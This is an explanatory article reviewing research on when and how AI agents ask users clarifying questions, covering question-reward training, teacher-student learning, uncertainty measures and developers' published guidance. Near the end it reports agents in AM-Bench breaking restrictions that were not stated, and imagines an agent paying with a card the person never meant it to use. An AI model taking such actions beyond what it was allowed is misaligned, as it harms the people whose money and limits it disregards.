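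Models asked an average of 1.42 questions (the paper also gives 1.48). Of the 210 combinations of a model and a set of questions, 61, or 29.0%, had negative scores. Each score is an average over many conversations, so the share of individual attempts that backfired may differ from 29%. Sixteen of the 61 negative scores were less than five points below zero. More discouraging, the best score was 40.3, so no model gained even half of what a list of preferences would have given it.

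Answers generally suited users better when models asked more questions. But when Li and colleagues required models to ask two, four or eight questions, the models' explanations suited users better in social reasoning and worse in mathematics and science, so asking too few questions can't be the whole problem. The researchers suggest that models overcorrect, changing parts of an answer that were already fine.

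Adapting to the user also made answers less accurate. Models were right 65.2% of the time with generic answers, 61.8% with the full list of preferences, and 60.1% after asking. Most of the drop came from trying to satisfy the preferences rather than from the conversation.

Newer models still have trouble finding out what people want. In Saracay and colleagues' shopping tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far worse when it had to learn the shopper's preferences than when it already had them.

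### Rewarding useful questions

Several groups have tried to train or prompt models to ask better questions. In September 2026, Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, proposed a training method called CIGAsk, which rewards a question by how much the reply helps. Let $y^*$ be the correct answer, $h$ the conversation so far, $a$ the question and $u$ the user's reply. The reward is proportional to

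$$\log P(y^* \mid h, a, u) - \log P(y^* \mid h, a)$$

which is the rise in the log-probability of the correct answer when the model sees the reply.

In one example, someone asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asks for more context, receives only a rephrased request, and gives a wrong figure. The trained model asks which period the person means, and the person's reply makes the request clear.

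This reward trains the model in how to ask but not when. A second reward adds 0.3 if the model asks about an ambiguous request, and subtracts 0.3 if it doesn't ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. With CIGAsk, the model's answers scored 0.795 on a 0-to-1 measure of how closely they matched the correct ones, compared with 0.581 with ordinary fine-tuning. The CIGAsk version asked for clarification on 87.3% of ambiguous requests and 26.0% of clear ones.

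Only about 16% of the requests were ambiguous. In 1,000 requests, the model would ask about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about 61% of its questions would be needless. Without the second reward, it asked about only 3.6% of clear requests but didn't ask about most of the ambiguous ones. The larger the share of requests that need no question, the better an agent has to be at recognizing them. Li and colleagues haven't tested the method on much larger models.

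### Learning from a better-informed teacher

In *ADAPT*, Patel, Puig and colleagues (2025) trained a student agent to ask for user preferences that only its teacher is given. Both agents make breakfast in a simulated kitchen for users with preferences such as non-dairy milk.

When the student and teacher choose different actions, the student sees both and suggests a question that might have led it to the teacher's choice. If the teacher adds almonds to the cereal, for example, the student might suggest asking about toppings. The question goes into the training data only if it makes the student noticeably more likely to choose the teacher's action.

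All the agents used Llama 3.1 70B, another model from 2024. The table shows how they did with users who weren't in the training data.

| Agent | Preferences satisfied | Questions per breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Trained student | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Teacher | 65.5% | 0 |

Training raised satisfaction by 8.6 points. Only five or six preferences applied to each breakfast, so the student asked four or five more questions than it needed, which isn't surprising because its training didn't penalize questions. At half a minute per question, the student would spend nearly five minutes asking questions for each breakfast, and the agent that asks before every action would spend 11. Some of that agent's questions were about things it could check itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat.

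The teacher violated about a third of the preferences even though it was given all of them, so asking about preferences would not have prevented these failures. In some cases, it fetched the butter and toasted the bread but never buttered the toast.

### Measuring what the agent is unsure about

An agent may hesitate because the next step is hard or because the request is incomplete, but only the second is a reason to ask the person what they want. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (June 2026) had agents report these two kinds of uncertainty as separate numbers. Matsnev instructed them to ask if they rated their uncertainty about the request at 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

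Matsnev removed details from half of the requests in a shopping test and a household test, then ran five models on them, including GPT-5.1. He scored the models with F1, which combines the share of their questions that were needed with the share of incomplete requests they noticed. The average F1 was 0.46 in shopping and 0.68 in the household tasks, compared with 0.18 and 0.39 for agents that reported only a general level of confidence.

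Many of the questions were still about requests that were already complete. Averaged over the five models, the share was about 29% in the household tasks and about 55% in shopping, where asking at random would have given 50%. Some of these questions may have been reasonable, though, because Matsnev counted a request as complete if he hadn't removed anything from it, and ordinary shopping requests leave many details unspecified. GPT-5.1 noticed only about a tenth of the incomplete shopping requests.

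The method also seems to have distracted the agents slightly, as the average success rate across all of Matsnev's tests fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. The user revealed the full goal whenever the agent asked, so the tests covered when to ask but not what to ask.

Also in June 2026, Deng and colleagues trained a separate small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to watch an agent work and step in with questions. Its reward, which resembles CIGAsk's, is the rise in the probability of the user's true goal after the reply. They report that the model raised success by 3.7% across five agents and added 0.3 steps per task.

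In one comparison, agents completed 15.4% of retail and airline tasks with no questioner, 14.9% with an untrained one and 17.8% with a trained one. The gains amount to about two tasks out of 115 in retail and one or two out of 50 for the airline. Training had a larger effect on how often the questioner intervened, cutting interventions from 4.2 per task to 1.3. Since agents did better with fewer interventions, most of the untrained questioner's questions were probably unnecessary.

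Deng and colleagues let the model in training score its own questions. When Li and colleagues tried this with CIGAsk, they got 0.607, compared with 0.795 when a fixed copy of the model scored the questions, so the choice of scorer may matter. Neither reward considers how bad a mistake would be, which value-of-information agents try to take into account. A question about nuts and a question about seeds earn the same reward if their answers are equally informative.

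### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, tells a model to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the time a question takes. The model should usually attempt a delegated job even if it is unsure of some details, but it might ask before a costly step. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task. It suggests that Claude send a question and keep working, or make choices that are easy to see and undo. It says pausing is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. Both companies revise these documents, so the details may change.

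This advice comes close to the value-of-information rule, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's response to the very busy user fits it fairly well, but the AM-Bench results fit it badly. Breaking a restriction can be the kind of damaging step that both documents cover, yet agents hardly ever asked when a restriction was missing. In that condition, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna never finished a task without breaking one. This result can't show whether Claude follows Anthropic's advice any better.

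### Too few questions or the wrong ones

Judged only by number, most untrained agents ask too few questions. The untrained agent in the breakfast tests asked roughly two questions when five or six preferences applied, and three of the four models that repaired software asked questions in at most 12% of attempts. GPT-5.2 is the clearest exception.

Asking about the wrong things seems to be a more basic error than asking too many or too few questions, because changing the number of questions doesn't correct it. In PrefDisco, models that had to ask more questions gave less suitable explanations in mathematics. CIGAsk's model learned to catch most ambiguous requests only by also asking for clarification on a quarter of the clear ones. An agent like those in AM-Bench might message the person to ask what kind of dessert they want, then pay for it with a card they never meant the agent to use.
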